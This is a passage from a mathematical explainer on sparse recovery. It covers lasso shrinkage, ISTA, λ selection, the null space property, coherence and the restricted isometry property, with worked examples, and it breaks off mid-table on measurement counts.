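Soft thresholding removes the entry of 0.4, but it also reduces 3 to 2 and 1.2 to 0.2. This shrinkage is a drawback of replacing L0 with L1. It is a systematic error, so more data does not remove it if λ stays large relative to the data. It also makes active units too weak in sparse autoencoders.

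When the columns are not orthogonal, let S be the support of the lasso solution, A_S the matching columns, and s the list of signs of the non-zero entries. According to Tibshirani and Wasserman, the non-zero entries are

x_S = (A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹A_Sᵀy − λ(A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹s.

The first term is the ordinary least-squares fit on those columns, and the second is the shrinkage. When columns are correlated, the second term can move an individual coefficient away from zero. A lasso coefficient is therefore occasionally larger in magnitude than its least-squares counterpart, although the L1 norm of the whole lasso vector is always smaller than that of the least-squares fit.

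A simple remedy, which Boyd calls polishing, is to solve the L1 problem, note which entries are non-zero (the support), and then run ordinary least squares on those columns alone. In the example, this turns (2, 0.2, 0) back into (3, 1.2, 0). *Prediction Suboptimality of the Lasso in Sparse Linear Regression* (2026) finds that if the lasso selects the true support with high probability, a suitable refinement step improves its predictions over a wide range of λ. This also holds when the selected support is not the true one, as long as the lasso keeps selecting the same one.

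Refitting can't repair a bad selection. If the lasso has selected an irrelevant column, refitting gives that column its full least-squares coefficient, which is noise. Shrinkage can also help when the real effects are weak. In one of Tibshirani's simulations, all eight coefficients were 0.85, and the median errors were 9.05 for subset selection, which does not shrink, 5.30 for the lasso with cross-validation and 2.30 for ridge regression. In another, with one large coefficient and seven zeros, subset selection did better than the lasso, with a median error of 0.64 against 0.89. Other penalties shrink large coefficients less, but they are either non-convex or require a second round of fitting.

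### Computing the solution

Basis pursuit becomes a standard problem after one change of variables. Write each entry as a difference xᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ, where neither uᵢ nor vᵢ is negative. The problem is then to

minimise the sum of all the uᵢ and vᵢ, subject to A(u − v) = y, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0.

If both uᵢ and vᵢ were positive, subtracting the smaller from each would leave xᵢ unchanged and lower the total. So at the minimum at least one of them is zero, and uᵢ + vᵢ equals |xᵢ|. Replacing the absolute values with these sums makes both the objective and the constraints linear, so the problem becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The linear programme has twice as many unknowns as the original problem. For signals with 8,192 samples, Chen and colleagues solved programmes with 212,992 unknowns.

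The same split turns the lasso into a quadratic programme. General-purpose solvers struggle with very large versions, though, and an image can have millions of unknowns. Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, describe a family of methods that need little more than multiplication by A and by its transpose Aᵀ. The basic method is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA. Starting from any x, it repeats four steps:

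1. Compute the residual y − Ax, the part of the data that x does not yet explain.
2. Multiply the residual by Aᵀ. This gives one number for each column, measuring how closely the column matches the residual.
3. Multiply these numbers by a step size η and add them to x. This is ordinary gradient descent on the squared error.
4. Soft-threshold every entry of the result by ηλ.

A safe step size is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, or anything smaller. Take the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap considerably, and let y be twice the first column, so that the true x is (2, 0). With λ = 0.5 and η = 0.5, the threshold in step 4 is 0.25. Starting from (0, 0), ISTA proceeds as follows:

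| Round | After the gradient step | After thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.60) | (0.75, 0.35) |
| 2 | (1.27, 0.55) | (1.02, 0.30) |
| 3 | (1.42, 0.44) | (1.17, 0.19) |
| 4 | (1.53, 0.35) | (1.28, 0.10) |
| 5 | (1.61, 0.26) | (1.36, 0.01) |
| 6 | (1.68, 0.20) | (1.43, 0) |

The second column resembles the first, so it receives a weight at the start. As the first column explains more of the data, less is left for the second to fit, and in round 6 the second weight becomes exactly zero and stays there. The first weight then approaches 1.5, halving the remaining distance each round. The support is correct, but the first weight is 0.5 too small, which refitting without the penalty would correct.

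Tibshirani and Wasserman give a test for whether x solves the lasso. If an entry of x is non-zero, the inner product of its column with the residual must equal λ times the entry's sign. If the entry is zero, the inner product must be between −λ and λ. At (1.5, 0) the residual is (0.5, 0). Its inner product with the first column is 0.5, which equals λ, and its inner product with the second is 0.3, which is less than λ, so (1.5, 0) solves the lasso.

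ISTA works by solving an easier problem in each round. *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint* (Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol, 2004) adds a term to the objective that cancels the interactions between entries, so that each entry can be soft-thresholded alone. The paper proves that the solutions from successive rounds converge to a minimiser of the original objective. Convergence can be slow, and Beck and Teboulle proved that after k rounds the gap between the objective and its minimum is at most a constant multiple of 1/k. Their faster version, FISTA, applies the same steps at a point computed from the last two results, which improves the bound to a constant multiple of 1/k².

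### The choice of units

The L1 norm depends on the units of measurement, unlike L0. Let A have the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and let y = (0.4, 0.4). The sparsest solution of Ax = y is (0, 0, 1), which uses only the third column and has an L1 norm of 1. Basis pursuit instead returns (0.4, 0.4, 0), which uses two columns but has a norm of only 0.8. The sparsest solution has the larger norm because the third column is shorter than the others and so needs a larger coefficient.

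Dividing each column by its length fixes the problem in this example. The third column has length 0.57 and becomes (0.71, 0.71). Its coefficient falls from 1 to 0.57, which is less than 0.8, so basis pursuit now selects the single column. Rescaling does not change which vectors y the columns can produce, or how many columns each y needs.

In a model of house prices, the L1 penalty on floor area depends on the units. A weight of £3,000 per square metre is about £279 per square foot, so switching to square feet leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the penalty on floor area by a factor of nearly 11. Freijeiro-González, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga (2025), in *Guidelines for LASSO and derivatives use under different dependence and scale structures*, derive this effect for orthogonal columns. When the squared error in the objective is multiplied by ½, the lasso keeps a column of length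 σⱼ only if the match between y and the column rescaled to length 1 exceeds λ/σⱼ. The threshold is lower for longer columns, so an irrelevant attribute recorded in small units can displace an important one.

The usual practice is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each coefficient then measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in its attribute, and the lasso applies the same penalty to effects of the same size. This convention rests on its own assumptions, and Freijeiro-González and colleagues warn that standardising columns one at a time can lead to wrong selections when the columns depend on one another.

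### Choosing λ

If the noise has a known standard deviation σ and the columns have length 1, λ can be set to σ√(2 log n), as Chen and colleagues do, where n is the number of columns. This is roughly the largest match that any of the n columns would have with pure noise by chance. With 1,000 columns, it is about 3.7σ.

The noise level is usually unknown, and *Autotune* (2025) describes cross-validation as the most common way to choose λ. The analyst divides the data into five or ten parts, fits the lasso to all but one of them, and measures how well the result predicts the part left out. The analyst repeats this for each part and for a range of λ values, then chooses the λ with the lowest average error. *On cross-validated Lasso in high dimensions* (2016) proves that the prediction errors of a lasso tuned this way shrink at the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

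For finding the right variables it is less suitable, because λ does two jobs. A high λ removes noise variables but shrinks the real ones, and shrinkage harms prediction. Suppose A has 100 orthogonal columns of length 1. Ten have a true coefficient of 10, the rest have 0, and random noise with standard deviation 1 disturbs each entry of Aᵀy. The expected results can be worked out exactly:

| Method | Noise variables kept | Total squared error |
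|---|---|---|
| Lasso with the λ best for prediction, about 1.14 | 23 | 33 |
| Lasso with λ = √(2 log 100), about 3.03 | 0.2 | 102 |
| Same λ of 3.03, then refitting | 0.2 | 12 |

The λ that gives the best predictions keeps more than twice as many noise variables as real ones. A λ high enough to exclude the noise variables triples the error, because it shrinks each real coefficient by about 3. Refitting the remaining variables without the penalty removes this shrinkage and gives the best predictions of all, but only because the real coefficients here are far larger than the noise.

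Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, proved that the best λ for prediction can select the wrong set of variables however much data there is. In their example, the outcome depends on a single variable, and the number of irrelevant variables grows with the number of observations. As both numbers grow, the probability that this λ selects the wrong set approaches 1. A higher λ can find the right set if the correlations between variables and the size of the effects meet certain conditions.

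Simulations also show that the lasso often keeps irrelevant predictors when cross-validation sets the penalty. Tibshirani generated data with three real predictors and five irrelevant ones, and chose the penalty strength λ by a shortcut version of cross-validation. The lasso included all three real predictors in 95.5% of simulations, but selected exactly those three in only 2.5%. Subset selection chose exactly the right three in 24% of simulations, but included all three in only 53.5%. *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026) also used cross-validation to choose λ, for models of survival times, and found settings in which larger samples increased the average number of noise predictors selected.

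An analyst who wants a short and accurate list of variables can use a stricter rule to choose λ. *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026) compares three such rules with the standard choice. The one-standard-error rule takes the largest λ whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) picks the model that minimises m log(RSS/m) + k log m, where m is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of variables kept. With 100 observations, each extra variable must lower the first term by at least 4.6 to be kept. The extended BIC adds 2 log n per variable, where n is the number of candidate variables. With 1,000 candidates, this raises the required reduction from 4.6 to 18.4. The lasso then admits few noise variables, but is more likely to miss real ones with small effects.

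## When the L1 answer is exactly the sparsest one

L1 minimisation must miss the sparsest solution for some of the equations built from exact cover. But for many matrices, basis pursuit always finds the sparsest solution if it is sparse enough. This requires that no other solution is as sparse or has as small an L1 norm. Both conditions depend on the null space of A, because any two solutions of y = Ax differ by a vector in it. Throughout, A is known, y contains no noise, and the columns of A have length 1 unless stated otherwise.

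### A matrix with five columns

Let A have four rows and five columns. The first four columns are the unit vectors e₁ to e₄, each with a single 1, and the fifth is c = (11, 4, 4, 4)/13. The system y = Ax is then:

y₁ = x₁ + 11x₅/13
y₂ = x₂ + 4x₅/13
y₃ = x₃ + 4x₅/13
y₄ = x₄ + 4x₅/13

The column c has length 1 because 11² + 4² + 4² + 4² = 13². Setting y to zero and x₅ to −13 gives x = (11, 4, 4, 4, −13), and the null space consists of the multiples of this vector.

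Suppose the true x is (−11, 0, 0, 0, 13), so that y = (0, 4, 4, 4). Every solution is the true x plus t times the null vector, for some number t:

| t | Solution | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−11, 0, 0, 0, 13) | 2 | 24 |
| 0.5 | (−5.5, 2, 2, 2, 6.5) | 5 | 18 |
| 1 | (0, 4, 4, 4, 0) | 3 | 12 |
| 1.5 | (5.5, 6, 6, 6, −6.5) | 5 | 30 |

The L1 norm is 24|1 − t| + 12|t|, which is smallest at t = 1, so basis pursuit returns (0, 4, 4, 4, 0). This vector has more non-zero entries than the true one, and their supports share no positions.

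Suppose one sign is changed, so that the true x is (11, 0, 0, 0, 13) and y = (22, 4, 4, 4). Along the line of solutions, the L1 norm is linear except where an entry passes through zero, at t = −1, 0 and 1, and its values there are 38, 24 and 34. The minimum is at t = 0, so basis pursuit recovers this vector exactly, although it missed the earlier vector with the same support.

### Uniqueness and the spark

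The spark of a matrix is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. Equivalently, it is the fewest non-zero entries in any non-zero vector of the null space. In the five-column example, every null vector has five non-zero entries or none, so the spark is 5.

If x solves y = Ax and has k non-zero entries, and 2k is less than the spark of A, then x is the only solution with k or fewer non-zero entries. The proof is the same as for the sea view in the example of the two houses. The difference between two such solutions lies in the null space of A and has at most 2k non-zero entries, which is fewer than the spark, so it must be zero.

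With a spark of 5, the condition holds for k = 2, so the vector (−11, 0, 0, 0, 13) is the unique sparsest solution of its system. A search over supports would have found it, so the failure in the example is due to L1.

The limit on k cannot be raised. If 2k is at least the spark, we can take a null vector with the fewest possible non-zero entries and split it into two parts with at most k non-zero entries each. If we then change the sign of one part, both parts solve the same system. For instance, splitting (11, 4, 4, 4, −13) into its outer and middle entries gives the two competing solutions above, which have two and three non-zero entries.

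Bruckstein and colleagues point out that this result is unusual, because in most combinatorial problems we can check that no small change improves a proposed solution, but not that it is the best of all. Here, we can sometimes confirm that a solution is the sparsest by counting its non-zero entries. If basis pursuit returns (11, 0, 0, 0, 13), an analyst who has never seen the true x can conclude from the two non-zero entries that no sparser solution exists. If it returns (0, 4, 4, 4, 0), three non-zero entries are too many to rule out a sparser solution this way.

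The spark cannot exceed m + 1, because any m + 1 columns in m dimensions are dependent. Recovering every k-sparse vector uniquely therefore requires at least 2k measurements. De Castro and Gribonval show that exactly 2k can be enough, using a matrix in which each column lists the powers 1, t, t², … of a different number t. But they warn that small errors in y can greatly distort the answer from such a matrix.

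Real data can have a very low spark. If the estate agent records bedrooms, other rooms and total rooms, the third column is the sum of the other two, so the spark is at most 3. A price that depends only on total rooms then has a unique 1-sparse explanation, but a model with two attributes may not be unique.

Finding the spark is itself NP-hard, as Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) proved in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* by a reduction from the clique problem. They construct a matrix with one column for each link in a network. The upper rows record which two points each link joins, and the lower rows contain powers of very large numbers. The matrix has a minimal dependent set of k(k − 1)/2 columns exactly when the network contains a k-clique.

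### The null space property

For L1 to succeed, the sizes of the entries in the null space matter as well as their number. A matrix has the null space property of order k if, for every non-zero v in the null space and every set S of at most k positions,

the sum of |vᵢ| over S < the sum of |vᵢ| outside S.

Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector if and only if, for every nonzero vector in the null space of A, the k largest entries in absolute value make up less than half of the vector's L1 norm. De Castro and Gribonval prove each direction in a few lines.

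Suppose the property holds. Let x be a k-sparse vector with support S, let z be any other solution of the same system, and let v = z − x. On S, |zᵢ| is at least |xᵢ| − |vᵢ|. Outside S, xᵢ is zero, so |zᵢ| = |vᵢ|. Adding these up gives

‖z‖₁ ≥ ‖x‖₁ − (sum of |vᵢ| over S) + (sum of |vᵢ| outside S).

The last sum is larger than the one before it, so ‖z‖₁ > ‖x‖₁. Every other solution has a larger L1 norm than x.

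Conversely, suppose the property fails for some v and S. Let x equal v on S and zero elsewhere, and let z equal −v outside S and zero on S. Then x − z = v, so Ax = Az and both solve the same system. The vector x is k-sparse, but ‖z‖₁ is no larger than ‖x‖₁, so x is not the unique solution of basis pursuit.

This half of the proof gives a way to construct counterexamples. For v = (−11, −4, −4, −4, 13) and S = {1, 5}, it produces x = (−11, 0, 0, 0, 13) and z = (0, 4, 4, 4, 0). The absolute values of the entries of v sum to 36. The largest is 13, less than half the total, so basis pursuit recovers every 1-sparse vector. The two largest sum to 24, more than half the total, so it fails to recover some 2-sparse vectors.

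The null space property of order k also implies that the sparsest solution is unique. If a null vector had 2k or fewer non-zero entries, its k largest entries would make up at least half of its L1 norm, which the property rules out. The converse is false, since 2-sparse solutions are unique in the example but L1 still fails to recover some of them.

Measures closer to the L0 count can do better than L1. Gribonval and Nielsen (2003), in *Highly sparse representations from dictionaries are unique and independent of the sparseness*, proved that whenever L1 recovers every k-sparse vector, so does minimising the sum of |xᵢ|^p for any p between 0 and 1. Lowering p reduces the largest entries' share of this sum. In the five-column example, the two largest entries of the null vector hold 67% of the sum at p = 1, 54% at p = ½ and 49% at p = ⅓. Because the last share is below half, minimising the sum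 at p = ⅓ would recover every 2-sparse vector. But the problem is not convex when p is below 1, so the minimum may be hard to find.

The property also covers vectors that are only nearly sparse. Let ρ be the largest ratio, over all null vectors and all sets S of k positions, of the sum on S to the sum outside it. De Castro and Gribonval prove that the L1 norm of the error in basis pursuit is at most

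2(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

times the sum of the absolute values of all but the k largest entries of x. For k = 1 in the example, ρ is 13/23 and the factor is 7.2. Suppose the truth is (−1, 0, 0, 0, 13), which is close to 1-sparse. Basis pursuit returns roughly (0, 0.36, 0.36, 0.36, 11.82). The support is wrong, but the errors add up to only 3.3, within the bound of 7.2. As ρ approaches 1 the factor grows without limit, so a matrix that barely has the property gives a weak bound.

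### Every vector or one vector

The null space property is a uniform guarantee, which means that if A has it, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector, whatever its support, signs and magnitudes. An engineer can therefore build a scanner without knowing which images it will record. A single k-sparse vector that basis pursuit fails to recover is enough to rule out the guarantee, as (−11, 0, 0, 0, 13) does for k = 2.

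An individual guarantee concerns one particular x. Move a short distance from x to x + tv, where v is in the null space. Each entry on the support S changes in absolute value by t·sign(xᵢ)·vᵢ, which can be an increase or a decrease, while each zero entry can only grow, by |t|·|vᵢ|. Basis pursuit therefore recovers x exactly when every non-zero null vector v satisfies

|sum of sign(xᵢ)·vᵢ over S| < sum of |vᵢ| outside S.

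Because the L1 norm is convex, checking short moves is enough. The uniform condition replaces the left side with its largest possible value, which occurs when the signs align so that no terms cancel.

For the support {1, 5}, the right side is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. If x₁ and x₅ have the same sign, the left side is |11 − 13| = 2, and L1 succeeds. If they have opposite signs, the left side is 11 + 13 = 24, and L1 fails. The magnitudes of x₁ and x₅ don't affect whether recovery is exact.

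Ten supports of size two, with four sign patterns each, give 40 cases. On every support except {1, 5}, the null vector's entries account for less than half of its L1 norm, so basis pursuit succeeds for all four patterns. It fails in only two of the 40 cases, both on {1, 5}, but those two failures limit the uniform guarantee to k = 1.

With a larger null space, checking every v directly is impractical. Fuchs found a sufficient test that uses only the signs of x, which the Python tutorial *Performance of Sparse Recovery Using L1 Minimization* compares with several others. Let A_S contain the columns on the support, which must be independent, and let s list the signs. Compute

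w = A_S(A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹s.

The inner product of w with each column in the support S equals the sign of that column's coefficient in x, so wᵀy = ‖x‖₁. If the inner product of w with every other column is strictly between −1 and 1, basis pursuit recovers x. Any other solution z must have a nonzero coefficient outside S, because the columns in S are linearly independent. Since wᵀy is also the sum of zⱼ times the inner product of w with column j, it is strictly less than ‖z‖₁. Every other solution therefore has a larger L1 norm than x.

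For the truth (11, 0, 0, 0, 13), w is (1, ⅙, ⅙, ⅙). Its inner products with e₂, e₃ and e₄ are all ⅙, so the test succeeds. For (−11, 0, 0, 0, 13), w is (−1, 2, 2, 2) and the inner products are all 2, so the test fails. The tutorial also describes Tropp's exact recovery condition, which uses the worst result over all sign patterns on a support. For {1, 5} the worst result is 2, so the condition gives no guarantee, even though half of the sign patterns succeed.

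An individual guarantee means that L1 returns x, but x may not be the sparsest solution. If the truth were (0, 4, 4, 4, 0), basis pursuit would recover it, but L0 minimisation would return the sparser vector (−11, 0, 0, 0, 13).

### Why the overlapping columns fail

The inner product of e₁ and c is 11/13, or about 0.85, so the two columns point in nearly the same direction and almost cancel when their coefficients have opposite signs. The vector 13c − 11e₁ = (0, 4, 4, 4) has a length of only 6.9, although the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 24. Combining the other three columns gives the same vector with coefficients that add up to 12.

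When their coefficients have the same sign, the two columns reinforce each other. The vector 13c + 11e₁ = (22, 4, 4, 4) has length 23.1. Since every column has length 1, no set of coefficients can produce a vector longer than their L1 norm. Any solution therefore has an L1 norm of at least 23.1, so none can improve much on 24.

If the last three entries of c are kept equal and the first varies, with c still of length 1, basis pursuit recovers every vector on the support {1, 5} when the inner product (overlap) of e₁ and c is positive and below ½. At ½ there is a tie, and above ½ basis pursuit fails for every vector whose two nonzero entries have opposite signs. But lowering this overlap below ½ raises the others, which causes the same failure on the supports {2, 5}, {3, 5} and {4, 5}. No choice of c guarantees recovery on all four supports, because a vector of length 1 in four dimensions must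 have an entry of absolute value at least ½.

Orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method, can fail in the same way. It starts with no columns and repeatedly adds the one whose inner product with the residual is largest in absolute value, refitting all the chosen coefficients after each addition. When y = (0, 4, 4, 4), the inner products are 4 with e₂, e₃ and e₄, 3.7 with c and 0 with e₁, so the method chooses e₂, e₃ and e₄ in turn and ends with the same wrong answer as basis pursuit. When y = (22, 4, 4, 4), it chooses c and then e₁, and recovers the true coefficients.

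### Coherence

Checking the null space property is also NP-hard in general. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always compute the largest share of a null-space vector's L1 norm that k entries can hold. A condition based on coherence is easy to check. The coherence μ of a matrix is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns, after scaling each to length 1. Computing it takes one pass over the pairs of columns.

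If y = Ax has a solution with k non-zero entries and

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then that solution is the unique sparsest one, and basis pursuit finds it. Donoho and Huo had an early form of this result for pairs of orthonormal bases. In 2003 Donoho and Elad extended it to general dictionaries, as did Gribonval and Nielsen, who also showed that the solution minimises the sum of |xᵢ|^p for every p from 0 to 1.

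The proof bounds how much of a null vector can sit in one entry. Let v be in the null space, so that the columns weighted by the entries of v add up to zero. Taking the inner product of this sum with column i leaves vᵢ plus the contributions of the other columns, each at most μ|vⱼ| in absolute value. Hence

|vᵢ| ≤ μ(‖v‖₁ − |vᵢ|), which rearranges to |vᵢ| ≤ ‖v‖₁ · μ/(1 + μ).

Any k entries therefore make up at most a fraction kμ/(1 + μ) of the L1 norm. When k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, this fraction is less than half, so the null space property holds.

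In the five-column example μ is 11/13, so the bound is 24/22, or about 1.09. Coherence therefore guarantees recovery only for k = 1, which is also the exact limit for L1. Both the bound and the L1 limit are higher if the five columns point from the centre of a regular simplex (the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron) to its corners. Every pair then has an inner product of −¼, and the bound is 2.5. The null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), in which any two entries hold 40% of the total, so basis pursuit recovers every 2-sparse vector.

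The same inequality on k also guarantees that orthogonal matching pursuit succeeds. Bruckstein and colleagues warn that the methods are still not equivalent, because they often behave differently in experiments.

### Why coherence guarantees are cautious

Coherence depends only on the two columns of a matrix that overlap most. If any two columns overlap by ⅓ or more, the guarantee is limited to k = 1, however little the others overlap. If floor area and number of bedrooms have a correlation of 0.85, the estate agent gets no guarantee for a model with two attributes, even one that uses neither floor area nor bedrooms.

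The proof also allows for a null vector in which k entries all reach the maximum share, but such a vector may not exist. Gribonval and Nielsen give an example built like the five-column matrix, from N unit vectors and one further column whose entries are all 1/√N. For N = 100, the coherence is 0.1, and the null space consists of the multiples of a vector with a hundred entries of 1 and one of −10. The coherence argument allows every entry to hold one eleventh of the total, so it guarantees recovery only up to k = 5. But only the last entry holds that much, and each of the others holds 1/110. It takes 46 entries to reach half of the total, so L1 recovers every 45-sparse vector.

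The table compares the largest k that each condition covers. In its last row, the columns are 256 single spikes and 256 pure tones, for signals with 256 samples:

| Columns of A | Coherence guarantee | L1 recovers every k-sparse vector | k-sparse solutions are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ to e₄ and (11, 4, 4, 4)/13 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Five corners of a simplex | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 unit vectors and one flat column | 5 | 45 | 50 |
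| 256 spikes and 256 tones | 8 | at least 14 | 15 |

For spikes and tones, the limit on uniqueness arises because sixteen equally spaced spikes of equal height are also the sum of sixteen equally spaced tones. This signal therefore has two 16-sparse representations, and counting terms cannot distinguish them. The figure of 14 comes from a sharper bound for pairs of orthonormal bases, which Gribonval and Nielsen report as (√2 − ½)/μ.

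Even an ideal matrix can't have a very low coherence if it has many more columns than rows. The Welch bound, which De Castro and Gribonval prove, is

μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

When n is much larger than m, the right side is close to 1/√m. The coherence guarantee then covers at most about √m/2 non-zero entries, whereas uniqueness can hold for up to m/2. With 10,000 measurements of a million unknowns, these limits are 50 and 5,000. The number of measurements the coherence guarantee needs therefore grows with the square of k.

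Tropp describes coherence as a quick check and stresses that it is not fundamental to sparse approximation. Cumulative coherence is a finer measure that sums the absolute inner products between a given column and the k columns that overlap most with it. The guarantee holds for k-sparse vectors if the cumulative coherences for k and k − 1 add up to less than 1. This condition improves on the simple bound when each column overlaps strongly with only a few others, but not for the flat column above, which overlaps equally with all the rest.

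In the tutorial's experiments with a six-sparse vector and a random matrix of about 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, Fuchs's sign test gave 0.20 and Tropp's support test gave 0.24, both far below the threshold of 1. The coherence test, rescaled to the same threshold, gave 1.44 and failed. A random matrix with 250 rows and 1,000 columns had a coherence of 0.30, which guarantees recovery for only two non-zero entries. With probability 1, such a matrix has a spark of 251, so solutions with up to 125 non-zero entries are unique. The restricted isometry property, which constrains sets of columns instead of pairs, gives much stronger L1 guarantees for large random matrices.

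## How many measurements L1 needs

The coherence guarantee for basis pursuit requires measurements that grow in number with k², because coherence compares only two columns at a time. A condition on larger sets of columns lowers the requirement to a constant multiple of k log(n/k) for most random matrices. Doubling the number of unknowns, n, then adds only a few measurements for each of the k non-zero entries.

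### The restricted isometry property

An isometry is a map that preserves lengths. A matrix with more columns than rows can't preserve every length, because it sends its null vectors to zero, but it may nearly preserve the lengths of sparse vectors. The restricted isometry constant δₖ of A is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₖ)‖x‖₂² ≤ ‖Ax‖₂² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖x‖₂²

holds for every k-sparse x. A has the restricted isometry property (RIP) of order k if δₖ is less than 1, although most theorems need a smaller value.

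When the columns have length 1, δ₂ equals the coherence. In the five-column example, both are 11/13, or about 0.85. The vector (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1) has squared length 2, but A maps it to (−2, 4, 4, 4)/13, which has squared length of only about 0.31.

Recovering k-sparse vectors requires the property to hold at order 2k. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) explains that the aim is to preserve the differences between sparse vectors, and two k-sparse vectors can differ in up to 2k positions. If δ₂ₖ is less than 1, A cannot map such a difference to zero, so the k-sparse solution is unique and L0 minimisation finds it. L1 minimisation needs a stronger condition. In *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing*, Candès (2008) proved that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector if δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

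### Why preserving lengths forces recovery

By the null space property, it is enough to show that the k largest entries of any non-zero null vector v make up less than half of its L1 norm. Sort the entries of v by absolute value and cut them into blocks of k. Let v₀ be the vector that keeps the largest k entries and has zeros elsewhere, v₁ the vector that keeps the next k, and so on. Since Av = 0,

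A(v₀ + v₁) = −(Av₂ + Av₃ + …).

The vector v₀ + v₁ is 2k-sparse, so the left side cannot be much shorter than v₀ + v₁ itself. Two facts limit the right side:

1. The later blocks are short. No entry in a block is larger than the average entry of the block before it, so the length of each block is at most the L1 norm of the previous block divided by √k. The lengths of v₂, v₃ and the rest therefore add up to at most T/√k, where T is the L1 norm of everything outside v₀.
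2. A keeps separate blocks nearly perpendicular. If u and w are k-sparse and share no positions, applying the RIP to u + w and u − w shows that the inner product of Au and Aw is at most δ₂ₖ‖u‖₂‖w‖₂.

Taking the inner product of both sides with A(v₀ + v₁) then gives

(1 − δ₂ₖ)‖v₀ + v₁‖₂ ≤ √2 δ₂ₖ T/√k.

The L1 norm of v₀ is at most √k times its length, so it is at most √2 δ₂ₖ/(1 − δ₂ₖ) times T. This factor is less than 1 exactly when δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, which is Candès's condition.

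In *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, Cai and Zhang (2013) raised the threshold to 1/√2, or about 0.707. Their proof replaces the blocks with averages of sparse vectors. If the entries of a vector have absolute value at most α and its L1 norm is at most sα, the vector is a weighted average of s-sparse vectors that obey the same limits. For example, (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) is the average of (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). More generally, they proved that L1 recovers every k-sparse vector if δ at order tk is below √((t − 1)/t), for any t of at least 4/3. They also showed that no higher threshold works for all k, because above it there are matrices for which L1 fails to recover some k-sparse vector.

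L1 recovers every 2-sparse vector with the matrix whose five columns point to the corners of a simplex, but its δ₄ is 0.75, which meets neither condition. Multiplying A and y by 1.155 leaves the solutions of y = Ax, and so the answer from basis pursuit, unchanged, but it lowers δ₄ to 0.67, which meets Cai and Zhang's condition but not Candès's. The RIP thus depends on the scale of A. For the other five-column matrix, no change of scale brings δ₂ below 0.85, yet L1 recovers every 1-sparse vector. As Tillmann and Pfetsch note, the RIP is sufficient for recovery but not necessary.

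The lecture slides *Convex Optimization M2*, by d'Aspremont, give a shorter argument that is independent of scale. Suppose every null vector v satisfies ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁/√K for some number K, so its weight is spread over many entries. Any j entries then have an L1 norm of at most √j‖v‖₂, which is at most √(j/K)‖v‖₁. This is less than half of ‖v‖₁ when j < K/4, so L1 recovers every vector with fewer than K/4 non-zero entries.

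### Why random matrices have the property

Suppose the entries of A are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1/m, and x is a fixed vector of length 1. Each entry of Ax is then normal with variance 1/m, so ‖Ax‖₂² is the average of m squared standard normal variables. Its expected value is 1 and its standard deviation is √(2/m), or 0.05 for 800 measurements. The probability that it differs from 1 by more than a fixed tolerance is at most 2e^(−cm), where c depends on the tolerance.

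A single support contains infinitely many vectors, but checking a finite grid of them is enough, because a matrix that nearly preserves the length of every grid point also nearly preserves the lengths in between. For vectors of length 1 on k positions, the grid needs at most Cᵏ points, where C is another constant set by the tolerance. There are at most (en/k)ᵏ supports. Adding up the failure probabilities over all the grid points of all the supports gives at most

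2 · (en/k)ᵏ · Cᵏ · e^(−cm) = 2 exp(k ln(n/k) + k(1 + ln C) − cm).

If k is a small fraction of n, this is close to zero once m exceeds a large enough multiple of k ln(n/k). An exhaustive L0 search has to check every support, but the number of measurements only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of supports.

The order k log(n/k) is the best possible for any method whose error on nearly sparse vectors is proportional to the size of what lies outside their k largest entries. *Extreme principal minors of Wishart and deformed GOE matrices* (2026) derives a sharp threshold for the RIP when k is fixed and the number of measurements is proportional to log n.

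### Ten thousand unknowns, fifty of them non-zero

Suppose an engineer wants to recover a vector with 10,000 entries, of which 50 are non-zero. Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues (2010), in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems*, proved that

2k ln(n/k) + 5k/4 + 1

For L1 to recover a given k-sparse vector of length n with high probability, 2k ln(n/k) + 5k/4 + 1 Gaussian measurements are enough. With k = 50 and n = 10,000, that is 594 measurements, about 6% of the number of unknowns. At 594 measurements, however, the paper's explicit bound on the probability of success is barely above zero, and it reaches 99% only at about 750.

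Candès and Recht (2011), in *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models*, obtained the slightly larger count of 2k ln n, which is 921 here. They also quote an earlier guarantee for randomly chosen Fourier coefficients, which required about 20k ln n, or 9,210 measurements. That is almost as many measurements as unknowns, so the earlier guarantee is of little use at this size, even though it has the right order of growth.

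These counts are individual guarantees, for a vector that is fixed before anyone draws the matrix. For the uniform guarantee that a scanner needs, Rudelson and Vershynin, in *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation*, proved a bound of 11.7k(1.5 + ln(n/k)). The table compares the requirements:

| Guarantee for n = 10,000 and k = 50 | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Every 50-sparse vector is the unique sparsest solution | 100 |
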